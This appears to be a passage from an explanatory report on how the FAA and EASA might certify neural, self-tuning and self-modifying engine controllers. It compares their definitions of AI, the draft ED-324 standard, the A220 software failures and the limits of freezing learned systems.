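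In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue of the standard, and a study of what that would require is due in June 2027.

Publishing the draft standard will not automatically settle how to certify a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how engineers develop a model and too little on evaluating the model that flies. The FAA wants evidence about measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the inputs. For an engine controller, a sensitivity test might measure how much the fuel flow changes when the inlet temperature reading rises by one degree. EASA worried mainly that the standard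 would come too late to support the agency's own rules.

### Three controllers under these rules

The rules lead to different results for a neural controller that engineers freeze before flight, an estimator that tunes itself within fixed equations, and a controller that changes its own limits.

| Design | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen neural controller | Learned AI: possible in principle, but no agreed method at Level A | Too critical under the initial limit |
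| Self-tuning estimator with fixed equations | May count as conventional software | May count as conventional software, depending on how EASA reads its definitions |
| Controller that rewrites its own limits | Learning AI: a research topic | Learning in operation not permitted |

A manufacturer of the frozen controller could ask the FAA for an issue paper, but would have to offer far more evidence than Collins did for its altitude adviser. In Europe, the manufacturer could start with a less critical use, such as a network that estimates engine wear for maintenance staff, who would check the engine before acting on the estimate.

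NASA's self-tuning estimator is harder to classify. It is a Kalman filter that adjusts a small set of numbers during flight to keep its engine model accurate. The FAA's definition of AI includes machines that make estimates for human-defined objectives, as a Kalman filter does. But the FAA is concerned about AI because its behaviour is learned rather than designed, whereas engineers write the filter's equations and decide what each adjustable number may affect.

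EASA's definitions are also open to interpretation. In a presentation on its AI roadmap, EASA defined machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. Taken literally, this includes a filter whose estimates improve with each sensor reading. But mefby reports that Issue 03 distinguishes AI from traditional programs in which people write and can trace every rule. Under that distinction, a fuzzy controller with hand-written rules is conventional software, while SCANN, which adds and adjusts rules using data, is probably AI.

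A neural network that learns in flight updates its stored numbers by a fixed equation, as an adaptive filter does, so the mathematics does not sharply separate the two. The practical difference is how many numbers change and whether engineers know what they mean. If a filter has five adjustable numbers and each must stay within 5 per cent of its normal value, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of extreme values. Engineers can test them all, although the worst case may lie between the extremes. A network with 1,000 adjustable weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such combinations, which is too many to test.

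The estimator has to meet the engine-control rules whether or not it is classified as AI, and NASA's researchers doubted that anyone could fully certify their estimator. The classification only determines whether the manufacturer also has to satisfy rules for AI.

The third design, which includes York's 2009 framework, is furthest from approval because both the controller and the standard for judging it could change. SCANN keeps its bounds fixed, so its safety is easier to argue. But it still learns in operation, which EASA excludes with no exception for learning within proven bounds.

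A manufacturer could avoid learning in flight by storing several sets of limits and programming the computer to switch between them according to the risk, as in NASA's emergency modes. Reviewers could examine every set and the conditions for selecting it before the flight, as they do for other control modes.

### Freezing behaviour when the engine can change

The A220 failures show both the value and the limits of freezing software. Investigators could identify the vane schedule that had contributed to the failures because every engine with that software version used it, and the FAA could then order airlines to restore the earlier schedule. If each engine had learned its own schedule, investigators would have had to work out which ones were dangerous, and there might have been no common version to restore. But the harmful schedule arrived in an update that engineers had prepared on the ground,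 so people can miss a mistake even when software must be approved before use.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Much of the industry also distinguishes frozen systems from changing ones. AIA, which represents US aerospace manufacturers, considers current certification largely suitable for "learned" AI, which is frozen, but wants new regulatory approaches for "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

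The argument against freezing a learned system is that the engine still changes. The FAA requires the developer to consider the full range of conditions the system will meet in service. If conditions later move outside that range, the safety programme handles the problem, as it would for conventional equipment. This can work for gradual wear across a fleet, but not for an aircraft whose turbine blades have just overheated, because collecting data, retraining a network and approving the result take far longer than the flight. Until the aircraft lands, the controller continues to apply rules that engineers checked for the engine as it was before the blades overheated.

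A twin-engined airliner can normally lose one engine and land safely, so reducing the thrust of a damaged engine or shutting it down is usually safer than letting its controller adapt to the damage. The case for adaptation is stronger when both engines are damaged or the aircraft needs thrust immediately, but a wrong adaptation would also do the most harm in those situations.

EASA's proposal allows the monitoring part of dynamic risk management. It would require organisations to monitor AI in service and detect when its performance deviates from what they expect. The monitor could warn the crew or trigger a response that reviewers had already approved, but the AI could not learn a new response.

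Regulators have traditionally assessed what happens if a system fails, without giving credit for accidents it might prevent. According to mefby, Issue 03 would allow a system with a proven net safety benefit to qualify for an assurance level one step lower. A controller that could help a damaged aircraft land safely would probably not qualify, because the reduction would not apply where a failure could be catastrophic, and the FAA already assumes that an error in engine-control software could cause the aircraft to lose all thrust.
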